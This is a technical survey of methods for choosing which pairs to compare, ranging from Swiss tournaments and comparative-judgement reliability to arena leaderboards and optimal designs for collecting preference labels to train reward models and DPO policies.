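A Swiss organiser uses only the number of wins to choose pairs. Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, treat the choice as a problem in Bayesian design. They start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the players' strengths and can include past results. The answers turn the prior into an updated distribution, the posterior. Their criterion is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so the best pairs are those whose results should change the organiser's beliefs the most. For one comparison, this equals

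expected gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

where p is A's chance of winning for given strengths, p̄ is its average over the prior, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the outcome in bits.

Suppose the developer already knows that two responses are equally good. Then p is certainly 0.5, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Now suppose that A is either clearly better or clearly worse, with equal probability, so that p is either 0.9 or 0.1. The average of p is again 0.5, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A rule based only on how even the match is would treat the two pairs alike. When little uncertainty is left, the gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) times the variance of the reward gap, so the criterion favours close pairs whose reward gap is still uncertain.

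To plan a round for 16 items, the organiser calculates the gain for all 120 pairs, then chooses the eight pairs that include every item once and have the largest total gain. There are 2,027,025 ways to form eight pairs, but a matching algorithm from graph theory finds the best one without listing them all. After the round, the posterior becomes the prior for the next. A developer worried about harmful responses could multiply each pair's gain by the chance that the pair contains a harmful response.

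Glickman and Jensen compared their method in simulations with random pairing and with the system used in tournament chess. The method did better than both in schedules of at least 16 rounds. Most chess tournaments have fewer than ten rounds, and a complete round robin of 16 items takes only 15. The method therefore seems more useful for large pools, or where the developer has good prior information, than for a handful of responses to one prompt.

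Better pairing can also help in short tournaments. Sauer and colleagues kept the Swiss format but replaced the official chess pairing rules with rules based on weighted matching. In their simulations, the new rules ranked players more accurately in almost every setting. The advantage was largest when players were close in strength. The researchers suggest this is because the official rules made upsets likely in every match in such fields, while their best rule left some matches predictable.

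### Simulated tournaments with 32 players

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) compares nine formats, in simulations with 32 players, to find which gives the most accurate ranking for a given number of matches. In the knockout, losers played on for the lower places, so every player had five matches and the tournament had 80. The triple knockout had three matches per pairing. Draw and process, a format from croquet, ran two knockouts with different draws and combined the results. Three formats had group stages. The other three were a single round robin with 496 matches, a double round robin with 992, and a Swiss system with five to 14 rounds.

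The simulations used six assumptions about winning probabilities. In three of them, the stronger player wins with probability 0.5 + s × (difference in rank)/100, capped at 1, where s is 1, 5 or 10. When s is 1, the strongest player beats the weakest 81% of the time. When s is 10, the strongest beats the second-strongest 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower. The other three assumptions come from the ratings of real competitors in chess, football and tennis. The researchers ran a million simulations for each assumption and counted inversions, which are pairs of players that the final ranking puts in the wrong order.

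The Swiss system ranked the full set of players more accurately than any other format with the same number of matches. A five-round Swiss tournament has 80 matches, like the knockout, but it produced fewer inversions in 56% of simulations with the chess ratings, 67% with football, 71% with tennis, and 94% when s was 10. Its advantage was therefore modest among closely matched players. The knockout and draw-and-process formats were about as good as the Swiss system at finding the winner. The triple knockout needed three times as many matches as the ordinary knockout but reduced inversions by less than 8%, which suggests that comparing new pairs is usually better than repeating old ones. Seeding improved accuracy by up to 10% if the organiser knew the true ranking, but by no more than 3% with realistic information.

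Sziklai and colleagues' other measures give extra weight to the top places, but none to the bottom. Under their three formulas, though, a player's chance of winning a match depends only on the difference in rank between the two players, so the top and bottom of the field are symmetric. A knockout in which losers play on should therefore find the weakest player as often as the strongest. This depends on the matches between losers, which an ordinary knockout leaves out. The simulations also assume no ties and a consistent order among the players. Chawla and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes violate the assumption of a consistent order.

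### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Education researchers have tested adaptive schedules on real judgements. In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly decide which of two pieces of student work is better, and software fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a British trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, less than 6% of the possible pairs. After four Swiss rounds, the software paired portfolios whose estimated scores differed by about 0.67. At that difference, the higher-scoring portfolio should win two times out of three, and the comparison provides about 90% as much information as an even match.

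The trial stopped after 17 rounds with a reported scale separation reliability of 0.95. This statistic estimates the share of score variance that reflects real differences in quality. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, and 1 − (0.67/3)² is 0.95. Anything that spreads the scores out without increasing the estimated errors in proportion will therefore raise the reported reliability.

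Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can do this, obtaining values above 0.8 even from random data. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain why. When two strong items meet, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent raises its estimated score a lot. The reverse happens to weak items. Many comparisons per item would even this out, but with few, adaptive schedules tend to stretch both ends of the scale. The bias arises because adaptive pairing makes misleading sets of answers more likely, not because it changes the estimates that a given set of answers produces.

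Critics objected that such simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and Vitello had examiners judge 150 English essays under an adaptive schedule and had other examiners judge the same essays in random pairs. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data. Without a penalty on extreme scores, the scores from the adaptive data had a standard deviation of 4.60, compared with 1.52 for all the data combined. The adaptive study's reported reliability was 0.97, but correcting for the stretched scale reduced it to 0.84. The random study's reliability was only 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with outside measures of the students' work. Adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain, but a much smaller one than the reported reliability suggested.

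Penalties reduce the problem, but developers still have to choose them carefully. The correction researchers commonly use left a standard deviation of 3.76 in the adaptive data. Adding fictitious comparisons with an average opponent, similar to the remedy Newman describes, reduced it to 2.59. Adding fictitious wins and losses between every pair of items worked best, reducing it to 1.91, or to 1.43 with a stronger setting. But the stronger setting shrank the scores from random pairs too much, so a developer can't use one setting for all schedules.

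The software company No More Marking responded by ending its investigation of its own adaptive schedule. Digital Assess, whose software ran the portfolio trial, had also seen evidence of a problem. Two groups of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate with reliabilities of about 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. Kimbell recounts that the company's researchers Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing items whose scores differ by at least 1.5 and waiting at least 15 rounds before trusting the reliability figure. A comparison at a gap of 1.5 provides about 60% of the information of an even match, so this fix loses much of the advantage adaptive pairing was meant to bring.

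Bramley agreed that this would remove the bias but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, given that random pairs are safe and only somewhat slower. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 16 items, that is 80 comparisons. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* reports that an adaptive D-optimal schedule gave similar scores to a full round robin with far fewer comparisons. However, its simulations did not include random pairs, so they can't show whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble compared with random pairing.

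In practice, the risk to reward estimates is greatest at the extremes. An adaptive schedule may rank the worst response correctly but still give it a much lower score, with more apparent certainty, than the labels justify. Having a second group of annotators repeat the exercise independently is a better check than the reliability statistic.

### Tournaments among responses and models

Developers now use these schedules with AI judges, so comparisons take computation rather than annotators' time. *ArenaRL* (2026) ranks groups of responses during reinforcement learning so that better ones can receive higher rewards. It seeds the responses by comparing them with an anchor and then runs a knockout, using about two comparisons per response in total. A randomly seeded double knockout that used similar computation ranked the responses less accurately. Seeding seems to have helped more here than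 in Sziklai and colleagues' simulations, probably because the seeds came from new comparisons of the same responses rather than past performance.

*WATERFALL* (2026) compares a round robin, a Swiss schedule and a cheaper format called KoH for choosing among trained policies. At one checkpoint, the Swiss schedule picked the same top three as the round robin, and its judge calls cost $8.48 instead of $15.40. KoH cost $2.97, but it was less consistent and needed six assessments where the Swiss schedule needed two, so it cost more overall and led to a weaker policy. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks models by their skill as therapists, found that four Swiss rounds gave nearly the same ranking as a round robin at about half the cost. Both papers use the round robin as the standard, so they show that the Swiss schedule agrees with it, not that either ranking is correct. *PsychePass* also found that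 its AI judges were strongly influenced by which model was presented first, an error that choosing different pairs does not remove.

How much a tournament schedule reduces the number of comparisons depends on the number of items. *DR-Arena* (2026) pairs research agents with similar ratings, which reduces the comparisons for n models from the order of n² to the order of n log₂ n. But for the six models it tested, n log₂ n is 15.5, while a round robin has 15 pairs.

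*DR-Arena* uses Elo ratings. After each match, a player's rating changes by K(S − μ), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, μ is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and K sets the step size. The final Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, unlike ratings from a Bradley–Terry fit. For this reason, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also considers a schedule that starts with random rounds and later switches to Swiss pairing.

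### How public leaderboards choose match-ups

The best-known public leaderboard began as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models chosen by the platform, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Under an earlier policy, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after release. Models in the top ten had a weight of 3. Under the policy of April 30, 2026, Arena normally gives public models equal probabilities, with adjustments, and includes at least one public model in every match-up.

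The adjustments have been controversial. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million match-ups involving 243 models and concluded that a few providers received a disproportionate share of the data and could test many variants in private and release only the best. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve visitors' experience. This practice concentrates votes on the top models, as a knockout does, and leaves weak models with less precise scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, reweighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased under any sampling probabilities. But reweighting cannot replace missing votes, and giving a few votes a large weight makes a score noisier.

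The choice of opponents can change the scores themselves, not only their precision, when the Bradley–Terry model does not fit exactly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found such a mismatch for closely related language models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The reward gap between them was about 45% larger in direct comparisons. A leaderboard that often matched closely related models would therefore produce different scores from one that rarely did. The paper hypothesizes that reward models may have the same problem, because their training data often pair two responses from one policy.

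*Inclusion Arena* (2025) proposes pairing models with similar ratings and tests the idea on recorded Chatbot Arena votes. This pairing did as well as or better than the original sequence of votes only when the limit on the rating difference reached about 250 points, a gap at which the stronger model wins 81% of the time. Tighter limits also left fewer usable votes, so the test does not show whether close pairings are themselves worse.

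*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tested adaptive sampling for learning which model people prefer for each type of prompt, using about 140,000 LMArena votes on 52 models. After 300 rounds, adaptive sampling did about as well as uniform sampling, and neither was much better than guessing. The paper suggests that the models were too closely matched for broad types of prompt to separate them. The budget was also small for 52 models, which form 1,326 pairs.

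## Selecting pairs to train a reward model

A tournament scores only the responses that take part in it, but a reward model must also score responses that no annotator has compared. It describes every response with the same list of features and learns how much each feature matters. One comparison can then improve the predictions for thousands of other pairs, so the best pairs to label are no longer the ones that connect a graph of items most efficiently.

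### Pairs as differences between features

Let φ(x, y) be a list of d numbers that describes response y to prompt x. In a linear reward model, the reward is the weighted sum θᵀφ(x, y), where θ contains the d unknown weights. When developers build a reward model from a language model, φ is usually the network's internal representation just before the final score. Liu and colleagues list d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

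A comparison of A and B depends only on the difference between their features,

z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)

The reward gap is θᵀz, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression with z as the input. The information matrix for the weights is

M = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

where zzᵀ is the d-by-d table of products of the entries of z. The variance of the predicted gap for any pair with difference z, labelled or not, is approximately zᵀM⁻¹z. The graph designs are a special case. If each item has a feature of its own, z contains a 1, a −1 and otherwise zeros, and M is the graph's Laplacian.

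Labelled pairs no longer have to connect all the responses, but they must differ in enough directions. If no labelled pair differs in a feature, the answers contain no information about that feature's weight. The formula also ignores any difference the features leave out. Suppose one response recommends 5 mg of a drug, another recommends 50 mg, and the network represents the two almost identically. Then z is close to zero, so the formula gives the pair almost no value, even if annotators would choose the correct dose 95% of the time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings, the numerical representations of text it takes as input. They ask whether embeddings that capture human values well might differ fundamentally from those best for generating text.

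Developers usually train the earlier layers too, so φ changes each time they refit the model. The matrix is then only a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks.

### How different the two responses should be

M grows with the size of z and with p(1 − p), but a larger difference usually makes the outcome more predictable. The trade-off is easiest to see with a single feature of positive weight θ. A pair with difference z has a reward gap of Δ = θz, and its information about θ is

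z²p(1 − p) = Δ²p(1 − p) / θ²

If the developer can choose any z, the best gap is the one that maximises Δ²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

2/Δ + 1 − 2p = 0

The solution is Δ ≈ 2.4, at which the better response wins about 92% of the time. With θ equal to 1, the information is 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.44 at 2.4, and 0.21 at 4.6. An even match provides no information, because with one feature the gap is zero only when both responses have the same feature value.

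Even matches were the most informative when the unknown was the gap between two particular responses. Here the unknown is a weight, and a larger z makes the outcome more sensitive to that weight. With several features, a match can be both even and informative if large advantages cancel out, but annotators may judge such sharp trade-offs inconsistently.

Aiming for 2.4 requires a guess at θ. If the true weight is twice the guess, the gap is 4.8 and the pair provides 42% of the information that the best pair would. If the true weight is half the guess, the gap is 1.2 and the pair provides 58%. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* therefore proposes maximin designs, which perform well for all weights. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derives D-optimal designs that use one attribute to adjust the probabilities of the answers.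 A survey designer could do this with price, but a developer who selects from generated responses can't adjust an attribute this way and must look for suitable pairs in the candidate pool.

### Scoring rules

The table lists the main rules for scoring candidate pairs in active selection. A hat marks a prediction from the current model, and H is the entropy of an outcome.

| Rule | Score to maximise | Pairs with high scores |
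|---|---|---|
| Entropy | H(p̂) = −p̂ log₂ p̂ − (1 − p̂) log₂(1 − p̂) | Predicted ties |
| Largest predicted gap | Absolute value of r̂(A) − r̂(B) | The predicted best against the predicted worst |
| Design matrix alone | det(Σ zzᵀ) | Large and varied differences |
| D-optimal on the last layer | det(Σ p̂(1 − p̂) zzᵀ) | Large and varied differences with uncertain outcomes |
| Information gain | H(average p) − average of H(p) | Pairs whose outcome depends on which plausible model is right |

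The sums are over the selected pairs, and a "past-aware" version of the D-optimal rule also includes the pairs that annotators have already labelled in its sum. Information gain is the criterion Glickman and Jensen used for tournaments, but here the averages are over plausible weights of the reward model. Its first term measures the total uncertainty about the answer. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty due to the annotator's noise, which would remain even if the weights were known. Developers can apply the same scores to combinations of a pair and an annotator.

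To see how much the rules differ, suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, and both estimated weights are 1, each with a variance of 1. The determinants include this earlier information and would be 1 without a new label.

| Candidate pair | z | p̂ | Entropy (bits) | Predicted gap | Design matrix | D-optimal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.005 | 0.004 |
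| A far better on both | (3, 3) | 0.998 | 0.02 | 6 | 19 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| A more accurate but less clear | (2, −1) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1 | 6 | 1.98 | 0.35 |

The entropy rule selects the near-copies, from which the model can learn almost nothing. If the two responses had exactly the same features, p̂ would stay at 0.5 whatever the annotators answered, and the rule would keep selecting such pairs. The predicted gap and the design matrix both select the pair with an obvious winner. The D-optimal rule and information gain both select the pair that trades accuracy against clarity, but they score the pair with an obvious winner differently. The D-optimal score assumes that the estimate of 0.998 is correct, while information gain accounts for the chance that the weights are far from 1 and the annotator's answer will be a surprise.

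### A comparison of eight rules

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules, including those in the table. For information gain, they used BatchBALD, which scores a whole batch at once. To show which comparisons each rule chose, they began with a reward that had two peaks on a two-dimensional map. In each of four rounds, every rule selected 200 comparisons from 1,000 random points. The entropy rule mostly paired points of similar reward, and the largest-gap rule compared extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor point.

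In the main experiments, the prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and the responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. Each round started with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which make 22,500 pairs. The researchers drew 20,000 of these as candidates, and the rules selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people. The reward model being trained was a small network with three hidden layers, which took fixed embeddings of prompts and responses as input. The researchers tested it on 2,000 other prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ranked the responses to each prompt and how good its top-ranked response was.

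The two D-optimal versions produced better reward models from a given number of labels than the other rules, on both datasets and with all three language models. Their results also varied less from run to run. They worked better with small batches and frequent refits, while batch size had no clear effect on the other rules. Refitting the small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so the researchers recommend small batches.

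The results support the theory, but the test conditions favoured it. The labels came from a reward model, which can score a difficult trade-off as easily as an obvious pair, so they lacked the inconsistency that people show on hard comparisons. The test also provides little evidence about networks whose representations change substantially during training, because the embeddings were fixed.

Shen and colleagues then allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. In most cases this made labels more useful under every rule, and the entropy rule improved the most. This is probably because responses to the same prompt share many features, which cancel out, while responses to different prompts differ more widely. The researchers point out that such comparisons make sense only if a single reward applies to all prompts, and that they help most if similar prompts have similar rewards. Their simulated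 annotator met the first condition automatically because it gave every response a numerical score. A person might find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of a contract.

### Choosing all the pairs in advance

The design matrix contains no predictions, so a developer can use it before collecting any labels. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Dope, which assigns each candidate pair a probability πᵢ to maximise det(Σ πᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ) and draws queries with those probabilities. The method also covers longer lists of responses, which annotators rank or rate. For such lists, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, under which the D-optimal design is also G-optimal. The design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, or 666 with 36 features,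 however large the pool is.

Dope's advantage over random selection is largest when the pool is unbalanced. Suppose 1,999 pairs all differ by the same amount in one feature, and one pair differs by that amount in another feature. Random selection would use one query in 2,000 on that last pair, while Dope would use half of its queries on it. Dope can do this only because the features already distinguish that pair from the others.

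Leaving out p(1 − p) does little harm when all the gaps are small. For rankings, Mukherjee and colleagues assume that θ and every φ have a length of at most 1, so no gap can exceed 2 and p(1 − p) stays between about 0.1 and 0.25. This may be why they found no benefit from a more adaptive design for pairs. In a pool with wide gaps, Dope could use many labels on pairs with an obvious winner.

In a test on 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each, Dope ranked the answers as accurately after 150 queries as the closest alternative did after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's dataset, with two answers each, it needed 300 queries to match the accuracy that the closest alternatives reached after 1,000. However, a linear model responded to the queries, and the researchers had fitted it to the dataset's labels using the same features as Dope. This guaranteed that the features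 could account for the model's preferences, which isn't guaranteed with real annotators.

### Concentrating on undecided pairs

D- and G-optimal designs reduce the uncertainty of the predicted gaps regardless of whether the winner is already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that this wastes labels if the aim is to predict which response people prefer. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, with a confidence interval from 2 to 4, and another has an estimated gap of 0.2, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. A G-optimal design would focus on narrowing the first interval because it is wider, even though it lies entirely above zero and the winner is already clear. The second pair's winner is still uncertain because its interval includes zero.

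Zhao and Jun therefore divide the standard error of each predicted gap by the gap's distance from a tie. Their design minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(zᵀM⁻¹z) / |θᵀz|

A G-optimal design uses only the numerator. Since θ is unknown, the main algorithm works in rounds. It begins with a G-optimal set of labels, estimates the gaps, and removes pairs whose winner is clear. Each new round measures the remaining pairs more precisely. At the end, the algorithm collects fresh labels for all the pairs it selected in these rounds, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers. Relabeling roughly doubles the number of labels.

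They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which selects the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |θ̂ᵀz|

For the two pairs above, this is 1 − 3 = −2 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the undecided pair comes first.

To show how large the advantage can be, Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that have no features in common, where every gap is 1 except for one small gap of ε. A greedy G-optimal method labels all the pairs about equally often and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When pairs share features, labels for the easy pairs also help with the difficult one, so the difference may be smaller.

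They also show that, to leading order, the main algorithm needs close to the fewest labels possible for any method. This guarantee weakens as the largest true gap in the pool grows. The constant in the comparison is about 1.4 if no true gap exceeds 2.2, but about 13 if gaps can reach 4.6.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's preference data, using fixed embeddings from Gemma 2 2B and a linear reward model. Each batch contained 50 pairs, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by the greedy rule than on pairs chosen by random selection, the entropy rule or three other methods. D-optimal selection did well at first and then improved slowly, while the entropy rule started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal selection slowed down because it doesn't use the labels,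 although their formula for it includes the current predictions.

In another test, the reward models each picked the best of eight responses written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two separate reward models judged the picks. On average over 1,000 prompts, the judges gave higher scores to the picks of the model trained on pairs selected by the greedy rule than to those of models trained with any of the five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

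A separate experiment tested the main algorithm on 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had clear winners, and the other 40 were close and differed along almost the same direction. The entropy rule used most of its labels on the close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. At about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the main algorithm had determined the winner of more pairs than any alternative. This measure closely matches the algorithm's objective, and 20,000 labels for 100 pairs is far more than a developer would normally buy.

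The objective is also open to question. Settling a preference of 51% takes about 500 times as many labels as settling one of 73%, and the proofs exclude exact ties because no number of labels would settle them. Yet putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order does little harm. The method also stops measuring a pair once the winner is clear, even if the developer still needs to know how much worse the other response is. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model that developers train with it. This question is the starting point for criteria based on the trained policy.

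### Estimating a neural network's uncertainty

Information gain distinguishes a true tie from an unfamiliar pair only if the developer has a realistic set of plausible models.

The approach that needs the least computation treats everything before the last layer as fixed and calculates M only for the final weights. With 4,096 features, M has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is manageable, whereas a matrix for all seven billion weights of a network would not be. But this approach leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. These networks can learn different features, so the spread of their predictions can reflect that uncertainty too, but each network adds to the training computation. If they all use the same fixed embeddings, their predictions will not vary over differences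 that the embeddings leave out. Dropout uses a single network and randomly switches off parts of it for each prediction, but researchers disagree about how well the resulting spread reflects real uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the uncertainty to a small number of directions instead. They train a network on a few initial labels, record its weights during training, and extract 200 directions that capture most of the weights' movement. After that, the weights can change only along these directions, and a normal distribution represents the uncertainty about the 200 coordinates. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each answer. It approximates the logistic curve with a straight line near the current estimate.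 The developer can then draw 100 plausible networks from the distribution to calculate the information gain of each candidate pair. The filter uses each answer only once, so the developer doesn't need to retrain on the old labels.

The main tests used 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and navigating a maze, with 60 queries per task and artificial labels. The filter predicted new preferences at least as well as an ensemble, dropout and two other methods, and it was about five times as fast as the ensemble. It kept its lead when every method used only five plausible networks. However, all the methods led to similar policies, so predicting preferences better did not lead to better behaviour.

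The choice of score also mattered. With information gain, active selection did at least as well as random selection for all five ways of estimating uncertainty. Entropy did worse than random selection for at least one of the five, and so did disagreement, which selects the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most.

The main networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of large language models. None of the five methods predicted preferences well when the labels came from a crowd of people with different tastes. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences.

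Overconfidence also affects the simpler last-layer rules. Suppose the model doubles every reward gap. If a pair's true gap is 1.5, the better response wins 82% of the time, but the model predicts a gap of 3 and a p̂ of 95%. The pair's p̂(1 − p̂) is then 0.045 instead of 0.149, so it looks less than a third as informative as it is, and the developer may pass it over.

### Filling a batch without duplicates

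If the developer scores every pair separately and labels the highest-scoring ones, a batch may contain many versions of the same question. In the example with accuracy and clarity, labelling the pair (2, −1) raises the determinant from 1 to 1.98, and labelling it again raises it to 2.97. The pair (−1, 2), in which A is clearer but less accurate, has the same score on its own, but labelling it second instead would raise the determinant to 3.31. The two pairs together are therefore more informative than two copies of either.

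Even without copies, pairs from the same prompt overlap, because the 45 feature differences among ten responses are all linear combinations of nine of them. More labels can still reduce the noise, but they give no information about directions outside the span of those nine.

Finding the batch with the largest determinant would require checking an enormous number of combinations. A greedy procedure instead adds the pair that increases the determinant most, updates the matrix and repeats. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this procedure with the design matrix alone. Because each pair adds less when similar pairs are already in the batch, the procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. This guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the reward.

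The method first collects pairs of recorded attempts at a task without labels. Once the pairs would increase the determinant by a set factor, it selects a batch that annotators can label in parallel. It stops selecting early if the batch reaches the determinant that labelling every collected pair once would give. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with artificial preferences, this version performed better than two versions without selection and used far fewer queries.

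Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They calculate the matrix for the entire candidate pool and measure, for each pair, how much the determinant would change if that pair counted slightly less. They label the pairs with the largest effect. This takes one calculation for all 20,000 candidates, but it does not update the scores as the batch fills. Two copies of an unusual pair get the same score, so both can end up in the batch. Smaller batches limit the waste, because the past-aware version accounts for the labels from one batch when selecting the next.

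Rules based on z can also miss duplicates whose features differ. Two pairs might contain the same medical question in different languages, and the network might represent them quite differently. Every rule based on z would then treat the pairs as different, although the annotators would be making the same judgement twice.

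## Selecting pairs for the quality of the trained policy

Developers collect preference labels to train a better policy, but a more accurate reward model may not produce one, as in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible reason in *ActiveDPO*: the reinforcement learning step may fail to exploit an improved reward model. Another possible reason is that some errors in the reward barely change the policy, so labels that reduce them bring little benefit.

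### Which reward errors matter

The usual objective for a policy π is

J(π) = average of r*(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r* is the true reward, the average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and the KL term is also an average over prompts. The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r*/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Han and colleagues show that any other policy falls short by exactly

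J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

If the developer optimises the policy against a reward that differs from r* by a small error ε, the shortfall is approximately Var(ε)/(2β), where the variance is over responses drawn from π*. For example, let β be 1, and let π* produce responses A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Overestimating the reward of B by 1 gives an exact shortfall of 0.068, and overestimating that of C by 1 gives 0.010. Overestimating all three by 1 gives no shortfall.

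This approximation fails for large errors. If the developer overestimates C by 5, C's probability rises from 1% to 60%, and the shortfall is 2.1, while the formula gives 0.12.

### The trace criterion

Han and colleagues choose pairs to make this shortfall small after DPO training. Their analysis uses two matrices. For a pair e, let g(e) be the gradient of the policy's implicit reward gap, a list of how much the gap changes with each of the policy's parameters θ. The design covariance matrix is the average of ggᵀ over pairs drawn from the design D:

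Σ_D = average of g(e)g(e)ᵀ

It measures how well the labels determine each combination of parameters. The other matrix is the policy's own Fisher information,

I(θ) = average of s(x, y)s(x, y)ᵀ

where s is the gradient of log π(y | x) and the responses come from the policy. It measures how much each combination of parameters affects what the policy produces.

With n labels, Han and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the DPO policy is, with high probability, at most

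C · tr(I(θ*)Σ_D⁺) / n

where θ* contains the parameters of the best policy, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ_D⁺ is the inverse of Σ_D on the directions that comparisons can identify. They also prove a lower bound of (β/2) · tr(I(θ*)Σ_D⁺)/n, averaged over a prior distribution of θ*. The lower bound holds for any method of choosing θ from the labels, not only for DPO. The best design by this criterion is therefore the one with the smallest trace. D-optimal rules such as Dope's use only a matrix like Σ_D, so they reduce uncertainty in directions that hardly affect the policy as well as in those that do.

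The two bounds depend on the design and on n in the same way, but their constants differ. C is proportional to the number of identifiable directions divided by the allowed probability of failure. With 128 directions and a 5% chance of failure, that ratio alone is 2,560. The bounds are too far apart to predict the shortfall, or to prove that a design with a slightly smaller trace will produce a better policy.

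Like Dope's design matrix, Σ_D leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which the proof replaces with fixed bounds. The criterion therefore overstates the information from a pair with a reward gap of 4.6, where the odds are about 99 to 1, by a factor of about 25.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) also choose all the pairs in advance, but they judge a design by simple regret. This is the largest reward gap, over all prompts, between the best response and the one that the fitted reward model ranks first. Their measure suits a developer who will pick one response from a list and wants to avoid a bad choice on any prompt. The trace criterion instead averages over prompts and over all the responses the policy might give.

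### How the proof works

The proof begins with the formula for the shortfall as a KL divergence. Near π*, this divergence is approximately quadratic in the parameter error Δ = θ̂ − θ*, and Han and colleagues bound it from above by a constant times ΔᵀI(θ*)Δ. For the lower bound they use the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the policies' probabilities directly. A lower bound similar to the upper one would fail for neural networks, because two very different sets of parameters can produce almost the same policy.

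They then work out how large Δ is likely to be. The variance of a single label is at most 1/4, so the random part of the DPO gradient has covariance at most Σ_D/(4n). The curvature of the DPO loss is at least a constant times Σ_D. The errors can therefore be large in directions where Σ_D is small, and weighting them by I(θ*) gives the upper bound.

The lower bound comes from the Van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound. The inequality limits how precisely any estimator can recover an unknown quantity from data with a given amount of Fisher information. Since the Fisher information in n labels is at most nΣ_D/4, no training method can avoid an error of the same order.

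### An example with three responses

When each response has its own parameter, the criterion has a simple form. If π_i is the probability of response i under the best policy, the trace is proportional to

Σ π_iπ_j R_ij

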